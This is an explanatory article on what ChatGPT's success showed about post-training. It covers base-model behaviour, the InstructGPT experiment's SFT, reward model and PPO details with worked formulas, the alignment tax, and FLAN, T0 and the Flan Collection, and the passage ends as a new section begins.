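# What ChatGPT's success revealed about the value of post-training

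## Base models, post-training and three claims about ChatGPT

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It replies to users' messages with text generated by a large language model, which is a type of neural network. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025) says it soon set records as the fastest-growing technology product in history. OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, a model already available to software developers, and explained that ChatGPT was made by further training a language model finished in early 2022. Many people concluded that this further training, now usually called post-training, had cheaply brought out abilities the model already had, and that this led to the public's enthusiasm. That conclusion combines several claims, and separating them requires knowing what a language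 model does before post-training.

### What a base model does with a question

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model processes a very large body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical weights inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters.

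A base model continues text, so it answers a question only when an answer is a likely continuation, and often another continuation is more likely. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because quiz questions in the training text usually come one after another. This output isn't evidence that the model hasn't learned that Paris is the capital.

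The best-known illustration comes from the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more writing assignments in French, one about a child who is curious about the games of the gods and ends up inside one of their stories, one about a young man's adventure in a distant age, and one about a child whose imaginary friend makes time travel possible. This is a rather good continuation, since a sentence that assigns a story may well be one item on a page of such assignments, and GPT-3 kept the language, the form and some of the theme. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after further training, started writing the story. In its version, the lost and exhausted frog finds a time machine and is soon hurrying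 through the sloping streets of an ancient city.

Jan Leike, a co-author of the paper, gave the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that GPT-3 continues a prompt as if it were "text on a random webpage".

The frog example is limited evidence. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompt to make their point, though they did not choose among the outputs, and they gave GPT-3 only the request itself. They also report that GPT-3 can do such tasks with more careful prompting. Their companion example is more informative. They asked what a certain list was for in a few lines of computer code, and GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options. Yet they report that GPT-3 does answer that same question about half the time, so a single sample is a poor guide to what a base model can do.

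Later and larger base models behave in much the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and what day of the week 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave Bush's name and dates in office in two sentences and stopped.

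### From continuing text to answering

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt, the text the model has to continue. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. A few-shot prompt also contains worked examples, typically 10 to 100 of them in the GPT-3 experiments. Neither method changes the model's weights. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, Brown and colleagues measured 64.3% accuracy for GPT-3 zero-shot and 71.2% few-shot. In a January 2023 interview with Arize AI, *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*, Long Ouyang described few-shot prompting as tricking the model into useful work. To get a summary, a user would paste in a few articles, each followed by its summary, then add the new article and "tldr" and let GPT-3 complete the pattern.

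Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model's weights. People write good responses to a range of prompts, and the developers train the model further on those pairs, still using next-token prediction. For the frog request, a paid labeller would write a frog story in French, and the developers would train the model to reproduce it. Researchers call this instruction tuning when the examples cover many tasks phrased as instructions, so that the model learns to follow instructions it has not seen.

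Preference data record labellers' judgements of existing responses. A labeller sees two or more responses to the same prompt and picks the best or ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The quality of the responses limits how useful the data can be. Ryan Lowe, another InstructGPT researcher, said in the Arize AI interview that ranking one bad summary above another is of little use, and that a model that summarises badly should first imitate some good summaries.

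Since labellers cannot rate every response a model produces during training, developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict the labellers' choices. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Ouyang compared this number to the score in a video game, with a better frog story getting a higher score. The score estimates what raters would prefer, which is not always what is true. OpenAI acknowledged in the ChatGPT announcement that its reinforcement learning had "no source of truth".

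Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these parts. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the score as the model moves away from the one RLHF started with, because a model trained too hard on the reward model's imperfect scores starts to produce responses that score well but that people do not like.

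"Post-training" covers every kind of training after pretraining that shapes how a model responds. It excludes prompting, search tools and documents supplied while the model runs, which Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, classes separately as inference-time augmentation. The term has also broadened. Lambert divides post-training into SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs a test on some code. That last method got its name only in late 2024, and OpenAI's account of how it trained ChatGPT includes no such stage. So a statement about "post-training" made in early 2023 usually concerns only SFT and RLHF, and it may not hold for the much more extensive post-training of later models.

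### The releases, 2020 to 2022

- May 2020: OpenAI's researchers publish the GPT-3 paper. The company then offers the model through its API, an interface that lets developers' own programs send prompts and receive text.
- January 2021: OpenAI deploys the first InstructGPT on the API, as a beta. This early version had SFT on written demonstrations but no RLHF.
- 27 January 2022: InstructGPT becomes the API's default language model, an event that OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).
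- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT as a free research preview. The training methods are those of InstructGPT, with one addition to the data: conversations in which human trainers wrote both the user's part and the assistant's.

ChatGPT came out twenty-two months after the first InstructGPT model. For the last ten of those months, OpenAI by default gave developers a model trained to follow instructions, but the general public mostly did not encounter it. For most of the InstructGPT project, according to Ouyang and colleagues, OpenAI picked the API's users from a waitlist.

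### Three claims in one lesson

The lesson that people drew from ChatGPT contains at least these claims:

1. The cost claim: post-training buys a great deal of usefulness for little compute.
2. The elicitation claim: post-training does this by bringing out abilities that the model had already learned in pretraining.
3. The success claim: post-training is why ChatGPT succeeded.

None of these claims entails another, though people tend to accept or reject them together. A short, cheap course of training might teach a model something new, in which case the cost claim would be true and the elicitation claim false. Or the abilities might all be there after pretraining but take years of labelling and enormous amounts of computing to bring out reliably, which would make the elicitation claim true and the cost claim false. Both could be true and the success claim false if the public used ChatGPT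 for a reason unrelated to post-training, such as its price. And the success claim could be true even if post-training had been extremely expensive and had taught the model everything people liked about ChatGPT.

OpenAI's researchers had made the cost claim well before ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred a small InstructGPT model to a model more than a hundred times its size, and they also compared the computing used in training. SFT on the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the RLHF stage took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations per second. They concluded that investing more in alignment, by which they meant training models to do what users intend, was at that time more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for the kinds of task their customers had.

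The evidence on the cost claim compares spending with some measure of usefulness, and both are open to dispute. Türkoğlu points out that the compute figures leave out the cost of collecting human labels. Usefulness here means what a few dozen contractors preferred on prompts sent to OpenAI. The compute ratio also describes only one training recipe. By Lambert's figures, the reinforcement learning for R1, a 2025 reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 5% as many GPU-hours as the pretraining of its base model, and the share at the leading laboratories has been rising.

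OpenAI also made the elicitation claim early. In January 2022 it wrote that one could think of post-training as a process that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach by prompting alone. It reasoned that training with less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining has limited power to teach anything new. This argument uses the cost claim to support the elicitation claim, and it seems weaker than it looks. A small training budget probably limits how much a model can learn, but we can't infer from it which of the model's later abilities were already there.

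Researchers can get better evidence by testing the base model itself, either prompting it carefully or sampling many responses to the same problem to see whether the ability appears. GPT-3 answering the code question half the time is a very small example of such evidence. If an ability appeared after post-training but no prompt or amount of sampling could find it in the base model, that would be evidence that post-training added it. Lambert has long defended the elicitation view, comparing the base model to a racing car's chassis, on which a good team finds a great deal of extra speed during a season. He now expects the view to hold only for lighter post-training, not for the compute-intensive kind behind frontier models.

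The claim about success differs from the other two because it concerns a product and how the public received it. Lambert states without qualification that RLHF was the technique that enabled ChatGPT's success. Lowe gave a more complicated account in the Arize AI interview, noting that the underlying GPT-3.5 had been available since much earlier in 2022 and took off only once people could use it for free and in the form of an assistant. Free access had nothing to do with training. The assistant form is harder to attribute, since it came partly from a web page with a chat box and partly from training on dialogues.

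Benchmark scores and labellers' ratings cannot settle this, however strongly they favour the post-trained model. The relevant evidence is the history of how use changed when the training improved but the price and interface stayed the same, and how it changed when the price and interface changed too. OpenAI came close to the first case when it made InstructGPT the API default, and according to Ouyang, few people knew even a year later that the model was open to the public.

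## The InstructGPT experiment: how a 1.3-billion-parameter model came to be preferred to GPT-3

The cost claim rests largely on one comparison, in which OpenAI's labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a base model more than a hundred times its size. Ouyang and colleagues made InstructGPT in three sizes (1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters), each by training the GPT-3 base model of the same size to follow instructions. How much we can conclude from the comparison depends on what went into the small model's training, who judged the outputs, and which prompts were used.

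### Prompts and demonstrations

The researchers needed prompts that looked like instructions, but customers of the original GPT-3 seldom sent any. A GPT-3 user who wanted baby names would type a heading and the start of a numbered list, and let the model continue it. So hired labellers wrote the first prompts. They invented tasks, wrote instructions with several worked examples, and wrote tasks to match the uses that people had described when applying for API access. OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT on these prompts and put it on the API. Customers then sent real instructions through the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on their prompts. Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from any one user, and drew the test prompts only from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data.

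Each stage of training had its own set of prompts:

- about 13,000 for demonstrations, of which labellers wrote 11,295 and customers only 1,430
- about 33,000 for rankings, roughly four-fifths of them from customers
- about 31,000 for reinforcement learning, all from customers and with no human labels

The labellers were about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. OpenAI tested whether applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked responses much as the researchers did, and whether they could write a careful reply to a delicate prompt. Once hired, the labellers could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

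Many of the labellers' demonstrations were very short. Half of those for prompts that labellers had written were 18 tokens or fewer. One prompt contains a recipe for stuffed zucchini and a request for a shopping list, and the labeller responded with just the names of nine ingredients.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on these demonstrations ran for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, which would normally be a reason to stop. The researchers continued because further passes improved the labellers' ratings of its responses, and they chose the final version by its score from the reward model.

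### Turning rankings into a score

The rankings for the second stage mostly compared responses from the SFT models, and the reward model learned from them.

Suppose the prompt $x$ asks for a story about a frog, and a labeller prefers the story $y_w$ to the story $y_l$ (for "winner" and "loser"). The reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives each story a score $r_\theta(x,y)$. Training minimises this loss:

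$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,E_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $K$ is the number of responses the labeller ranked, $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs among them, and $E$ is an average over the dataset $D$. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

If the reward model gives the preferred story a score of 1.2 and the other story 0.2, the difference is 1. Since $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, the model in effect predicts a 73% chance that a labeller will prefer the first story. The loss for this pair is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31, using natural logarithms. If the labeller had preferred the second story, which the model gave a 27% chance, the loss would have been 1.31. Lowering the average loss therefore pushes the two scores apart when labellers consistently prefer the same story, and keeps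 them close when labellers are split.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would produce the same loss as scores of 1.2 and 0.2, so the scale has no natural zero. Before the next stage, the researchers shifted the scale so that the labellers' own demonstrations scored 0 on average.

The factor in front of the loss relates to how the researchers grouped the pairs to avoid overfitting. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight of the 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model trained on the same response up to eight separate times and overfitted in a single pass through the data. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step gave much better predictions. It also took less computation, since the model had to score each of the nine responses only once.

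Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict the preferences of people whose data they were not trained on. They divided the labellers into five groups and trained on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted which response a labeller preferred 72.4% of the time for labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of the time for those in the group left out. Two labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the reward models probably had little left to learn about the average labeller's taste.

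All three sizes of InstructGPT were trained with the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, because a 175-billion-parameter one was unstable in training and would have needed far more computing. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT therefore relied on scores from a model more than four times its size. This doesn't undermine the comparison with GPT-3, because the reward model is needed only for training and a user runs the small model alone.

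### The reinforcement learning objective

No human rates anything in the third stage. Each episode consists of one response to a customer's prompt and one score from the reward model, and the algorithm that adjusts the weights is called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Training ran for 256,000 episodes, or about eight responses for each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues maximised an objective that in simplified notation is:

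$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\Big[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the supervised model that the stage began with, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that $\pi$ gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. The variable $z$ is a passage from the pretraining data $P$. The first term in the brackets is the reward model's score.

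The second term is the KL penalty, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the new model and its probability under the SFT model. If the two probabilities are equal, the penalty is zero. It grows as the new model makes the response more probable. For example, if each token in a 50-token story becomes twice as probable, the logarithm of the ratio is 50 × log 2, or 34.7. With the researchers' setting of $\beta = 0.02$, the penalty is 0.69, which reduces a reward model score of 1.2 to 0.51. Labellers gave poor ratings both to models trained with no penalty and to models trained with a penalty a hundred times stronger.

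The last term uses passages from GPT-3's original pretraining data instead of customers' prompts, and rewards the model for continuing to predict them well, with a weight of $\gamma = 27.8$. Training processed eight such passages for every episode of reinforcement learning, which doubled the training time. The researchers added this pretraining mix to repair damage that reinforcement learning alone had done to other abilities. In their results, "InstructGPT" refers to the models trained with this mix.

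### What the labellers preferred

In the main evaluation, labellers compared each model's responses with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which the researchers chose as the baseline because its quality was near the middle of the group. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which labellers preferred its response. The largest InstructGPT had a win rate of 73.4%, so the ranking data and reinforcement learning added a lot to what the demonstrations had achieved.

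The famous result comes from comparing win rates against the SFT model. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT had a higher win rate than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. This doesn't prove that InstructGPT would win a direct comparison, because the model with the lower win rate could still be the better of the two on prompts where both lose to the SFT model. That seems unlikely here, but Ouyang and colleagues give no head-to-head percentage for the pair.

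Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. Because the models are the same size, this often-quoted figure shows the effect of the training, but it doesn't show how the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT compared with GPT-3.

When GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt, the large InstructGPT's outputs were preferred 71% of the time, give or take 4 points, down from 85%. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for text that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions, and the prompt with the highest reward model scores was used. If 50% is parity, the prompt closed about two-fifths of the gap between the models by this crude measure. A user who knew how to write such a prompt would have gained less from InstructGPT than the 85% figure suggests, though still quite a lot.

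Labellers also found that GPT-3 failed to attempt the right task, and ignored explicit constraints such as a two-paragraph limit, more often than InstructGPT models did. On tasks where the response should use only information in the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT models made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The shopping list example shows both what improved and what remained wrong. GPT-3 continued the recipe with an instruction to bake the zucchini for 20 to 25 minutes. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT wrote a similar instruction but then listed ingredients, including eight zucchini and a pound of ground beef, quantities that appear nowhere in the recipe. Most people would probably still prefer InstructGPT's response to GPT-3's.

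This partly explains how such a small model could win. Generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts in the ranking data, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. If a customer asks for a story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach, a model with 1.3 billion parameters may well write an adequate one. GPT-3 could presumably write a better one, but it may respond with something that isn't a story, and a labeller will usually prefer the adequate story. The few-shot result suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, since the small model also beat GPT-3 when GPT-3 had been shown what to do.

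### The cost

Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT took under 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reports that it also required about 20,000 hours of human feedback. For 40 contractors, that is 500 hours each, or around three months of full-time work. Ouyang and colleagues did not disclose the labellers' hourly pay or the total spent on them, so outsiders cannot calculate the combined cost of computing and labour. Most of the prompts in the later stages came from API customers already using an earlier InstructGPT, so a company without an API would have had the added expense of obtaining prompts.

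Even so, the labour almost certainly cost little compared with training GPT-3. In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues restricted their conclusion about where to invest to their customers' mix of language tasks. They repeated the conclusion without that limit in the version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year. The limit matters because the only measure of benefit in their argument is preference on those customers' prompts, and the two models could rank in the opposite order on other tasks.

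### Whose preferences these were

The evaluation favoured InstructGPT because its test prompts came from people writing for an InstructGPT model. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results hardly changed, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before. This is fairly strong evidence that the format of the prompts did not cause the preference for InstructGPT.

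Most of the people who judged the models had also supplied training data, so InstructGPT might have learned only their particular tastes. To check this, the researchers hired a second group who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labellers. Its members agreed with each other 77% of the time, slightly more than the original labellers did.

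The second group of labellers still came from the same two suppliers and worked for the same company. Only 19 labellers answered a survey about themselves. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three-quarters were under 35. Over 96% of the data was in English. The customers were an unusual group as well, because OpenAI employees were first on the API's waitlist. Labellers saw only the prompt, so they had to guess what the customer wanted.

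OpenAI's instructions shaped the judgements too. The researchers suspect that InstructGPT hedges too much partly because they told labellers to reward humility about uncertain matters. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the large InstructGPT wrote that there were too many unpredictable factors to say, and then listed some possibilities, among them that the pumpkin would be obliterated. (GPT-3 wrote that pumpkins are strong magnets.)

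OpenAI reported in August 2022 that customers on average preferred InstructGPT, but that some found it significantly less creative than the pretrained models. The company had not noticed this when it ran InstructGPT on public benchmarks.

### Truthfulness and toxicity

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. In human evaluations, most of the models trained with PPO gave truthful and informative answers somewhat more often than GPT-3. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, the model in the famous comparison, which did slightly worse than the GPT-3 of its own size.

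The March 2022 paper also summarizes InstructGPT as truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3, while the conference version says only "more often". The researchers thank two colleagues for pointing out that the automatic scoring of TruthfulQA had overstated the gains.

Whether InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 depended on the prompt. When Ouyang and colleagues asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when they asked for biased and offensive text, InstructGPT was considerably more toxic than GPT-3. One would expect this pattern from training that mainly taught the model to follow instructions.

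### The alignment tax

Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts made the models worse on several standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax, the performance a model loses on other tasks when developers train it to behave as they want. They worried that a high tax would encourage people to use more capable models that lacked this training.

The table gives few-shot scores on four tests. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. SQuADv2 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage does not answer. Questions in DROP, such as which age group in a town was the second largest, require some counting or arithmetic. The last test is translation from French to English. Higher scores are better on all four tests, but the scales differ.

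| Test | GPT-3, 175B | 175B after RLHF without pretraining mix | InstructGPT, 175B | GPT-3, 1.3B | InstructGPT, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 55.0 | 55.9 |
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 58.9 | 58.3 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 25.4 | 23.9 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 31.4 | 27.7 |

Without the pretraining mix, the largest model lost about a quarter of its score on SQuADv2 and a third on translation. Adding the mix recovered most of these losses, and labellers liked the resulting models about as much as those trained without it. The recovery looks less complete in the zero-shot tests, where the models saw no worked examples. The largest InstructGPT scored 15.2 on DROP in these tests against GPT-3's 27.5, and 59.9 on SQuADv2 against 64.3.

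Strengthening the KL penalty did not remove the losses on DROP and SQuADv2, even when the researchers raised it to a hundred times its usual strength on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. This is probably because the penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, so it does little to preserve the model's behavior on other kinds of text. These results come from one training recipe from 2022, and a different recipe could cause larger or smaller losses.

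The last two columns are the most relevant to the small model's victory. Post-training greatly raised labellers' opinion of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, yet its scores on HellaSwag and SQuADv2 changed by less than a point, and its scores on DROP and translation fell. Labellers preferred it to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 even though it remained far behind on all four tests and was much worse at reading and translation.

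### A task where size decided the result

An experiment from outside OpenAI found an even wider gap. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues tested whether language models can revise a text in response to criticism. They generated sentences that mixed the words "nice person" with up to ten insults, and asked each model to remove one, two or three specific insults and leave everything else unchanged. They counted a response as correct only if it matched the target sentence exactly.

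The InstructGPT model with roughly 1.3 billion parameters succeeded 2.5% of the time. At 175 billion parameters, InstructGPT succeeded 35.6% of the time and GPT-3 38.5%, a small difference that could be chance. Success depended on the number of parameters, and instruction training made little difference at either size.

The team used the versions of these models on OpenAI's API, and OpenAI had stated in January 2022 that it trained those by a slightly different method from the one in the paper. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) identifies the method as FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on labellers' demonstrations and on model responses that labellers had given the top rating. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, records that many people had wrongly assumed these API models were trained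 with RLHF. When Scheurer's team repeated the test in 2023, the figures were nearly the same, at 2.2% for the small tuned model and 38.5% for the large GPT-3.

So the small model that failed at removing insults was trained on the same human feedback as the one labellers had preferred to GPT-3, but without the reinforcement learning. The task was also narrow, and its prompts ended in a half-finished sentence for the model to complete, a format that suits a base model. The benchmark scores in the table come from the preferred 1.3-billion-parameter model itself and cover several kinds of task, and there too it scored well below GPT-3.

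## FLAN and T0: instruction tuning before ChatGPT

Other organisations besides OpenAI were training language models to follow instructions in 2021. In September, six months before the InstructGPT paper, researchers at Google published FLAN, short for "Finetuned Language Net". A month later BigScience, an open research collaboration organised by the company Hugging Face, published T0. Both teams used only supervised fine-tuning, without preference data or reinforcement learning, and measured success by accuracy on standard tests. Their results independently check the cost and elicitation claims. The two papers also published much of the method behind ChatGPT a year before its release, which has led to the claim that the industry overlooked it.

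### How Google built FLAN

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) started from LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion parameters that Google had pretrained on web documents, dialogue and Wikipedia. They reused 62 public datasets instead of paying people to write demonstrations, and sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task. The clusters included translation, sentiment analysis (is this film review positive?) and natural language inference (does one sentence follow from another?).

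These datasets pair inputs with correct outputs but contain no instructions, so the researchers wrote ten templates for each dataset to add them. "The dog runs", paired with "Le chien court", became a request to translate the sentence into French. Up to three of the templates reversed the task, so a dataset of labelled film reviews could also produce requests to write a review. For classification tasks, the researchers added a list of the permitted answers.

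A model trained on 62 datasets may do well on another simply because the new dataset resembles something in the training data. To guard against this, Wei and colleagues held out whole clusters of related datasets. Before testing FLAN on natural language inference, they trained a version without any inference datasets, and they also left out the paraphrase datasets because the two tasks are so similar. Each cluster they tested therefore needed its own training run.

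Instruction tuning FLAN took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips and used less than 2% as many training steps as pretraining. Its 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each came to about 246 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion in the pretraining corpus. These figures are good evidence that instruction tuning costs little compared with pretraining, although they leave out the human labour that had gone into the 62 datasets over the years.

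FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in the prompt. On 10 datasets, FLAN without examples beat GPT-3 with them. These counts use whichever template scored best on a separate set of labelled examples, so they slightly overstate how well FLAN would do for an ordinary user.

A more serious problem is that FLAN and GPT-3 came from different base models. FLAN beat GPT-3 by a large margin on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, but FLAN's base model, LaMDA-PT, already did well on it before instruction tuning. Comparing FLAN with LaMDA-PT better shows what the tuning did, and this comparison also favours FLAN. Bosma and Wei (2021), in *Introducing FLAN*, report an improvement over zero-shot prompting on 21 of the 25 tasks. The researchers gave LaMDA-PT the prompts written for GPT-3 because LaMDA-PT could make little use of plain instructions.

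Instruction tuning helped least on tasks that involved finishing a sentence or paragraph. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such tests of common sense and pronoun reference. This makes sense if instruction tuning mainly teaches a model what task to do, because a base model can already infer the task from an unfinished sentence.

### Which parts of the recipe mattered

Wei and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time. They first increased the number of training clusters from one to seven and tested on three held-out clusters. Average performance rose with nearly every added cluster (sentiment analysis contributed almost nothing) and had not levelled off by the seventh.

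Next they removed the instructions. One version of the model trained on bare inputs and outputs, and another trained on inputs labeled only with the name of the task and dataset. Both did much worse than FLAN on held-out tasks, even though they trained on the same examples. So practice on many tasks was not enough by itself, and the model also had to learn to connect a description in ordinary language with the task it described.

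These two results fit the elicitation claim fairly well. Google's Bosma and Wei described their work in those terms in October 2021, three months before OpenAI wrote that its training "unlocks" abilities. They presented FLAN as an answer to the question of how best to "unlock" a model's knowledge, and called instruction tuning "the metaphorical dessert to the main course of pretraining". The steady gains from extra clusters are harder to reconcile with the simplest version of the claim, in which a little training brings out every ability at once.

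The third experiment varied model size. Instruction tuning greatly improved performance on held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters, but made it worse at 8 billion, 2 billion and 422 million. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the 40 or so training tasks might use up a small model's whole capacity, while a large model has room left to learn the general skill of following instructions.

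### T0: a smaller model and prompts from the public

Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, asked whether a much smaller model could learn the same skill. T0 has 11 billion parameters and is built on Google's T5, which differs from GPT-3 in having one part that reads the whole input and another that writes the output. Google pretrained T5 mostly with masked language modelling, in which the model fills in stretches of text removed from a passage. Google then trained it on another 100 billion tokens of ordinary text continuation, and BigScience started from that version.

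The prompts came from an open call to researchers. Thirty-six people from 24 institutions in eight countries contributed, and the organisers encouraged them to vary their style as long as the prompts were grammatical and understandable. When the paper was written, the collection held 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, and T0 used part of the collection. In one prompt for identifying duplicate questions, the user says they are an administrator on the question-and-answer site Quora and asks whether they can merge two posts.

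Webson and colleagues held out four types of task: inference, pronoun reference, sentence completion and choosing between the senses of a word. T0 matched or beat every size of GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets for these tasks, with a sixteenth as many parameters as the largest GPT-3. Their scoring was stricter than Google's in that they reported the median over all prompts for a dataset and never picked the best. But they were less strict about holding out related tasks, since they trained T0 on paraphrase datasets and then tested it on inference, a combination the FLAN team had avoided.

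The two exceptions were HellaSwag and Winogrande, where the task is to complete a text. When the team dropped the instructions from HellaSwag and gave T0 only the unfinished passage, the model's median score rose from 33.65% to 57.93%, about the same as FLAN's. T0 already had the ability, but the instructions had lowered its score. On Winogrande the same change made no real difference.

The team also ran a small test of GPT-3, which suggests that prompting was fragile at the time. They tried ten differently worded prompts on RTE, an inference test with two possible answers. The wording from the GPT-3 paper scored 58.8%, while the other nine had a median of 52.96%, barely better than guessing. T0 beat GPT-3 on every inference dataset, but the same T5 model without the prompted training did not. The experiment does not show whether training on other tasks brought out a latent ability to judge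 inferences or practice with paraphrases taught T0 something close to that ability.

### Flan-PaLM and the Flan Collection

In October 2022 Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google applied instruction tuning to PaLM, a base model with 540 billion parameters, using more than 1,800 tasks. Wei and Tay (2022), in *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute*, report that this took 0.2% of the compute used in pretraining. The training mixed plain instructions, few-shot prompts and chain-of-thought examples, where written-out reasoning comes before the answer. The same post describes Flan-U-PaLM, which beat the original PaLM by 10% across four demanding sets of benchmarks and scored 75.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Instruction tuning doesn't account for all of that gain, because Flan-U-PaLM also had a short extra stage of pretraining.

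Wei and Tay published this on 29 November 2022, the day before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They reported benchmark scores and also pointed out that tuning makes models easier to use because people no longer need to engineer their prompts.

The most careful study of the ingredients, *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023), came two months later. It tuned copies of one T5 model with 3 billion parameters on different public datasets, so any difference in the results had to come from the tuning. On MMLU without worked examples, the copy tuned on the original FLAN data scored 41.4, the one tuned on an expanded version of T0's data scored 46.1, and the one tuned on the new collection scored 50.3. With worked examples, the scores were 34.8, 34.1 and 52.4, a much wider lead for the new collection. Its 52.4 also beat the 47.1 of OPT-IML-Max, an instruction-tuned model with 175 billion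 parameters.

Much of the improvement came from simple techniques. When the researchers removed the reversed tasks, which gave the model an answer and had it write the question, the zero-shot MMLU score fell from 50.3 to 41.7. Mixing in a small share of few-shot prompts also made the model better at zero-shot prompts, although the team had expected a trade-off. They noted that OpenAI had mixed the two kinds of prompt in InstructGPT without examining the choice, and they called this mixing underappreciated.

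These results complicate the idea that a base model contains a fixed stock of ability for post-training to release. Depending on the tuning data, the same 3-billion-parameter model ranged from mediocre to better than a model 58 times its size. The earlier datasets may have left most of its ability unused, or the 1,800 tasks, some with worked-out reasoning, may have taught it new abilities.

### Why small models lost in one experiment and won in another

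The FLAN and InstructGPT papers appear to contradict each other. Google found that instruction tuning made an 8-billion-parameter model worse, while OpenAI found that it made a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferable to GPT-3.

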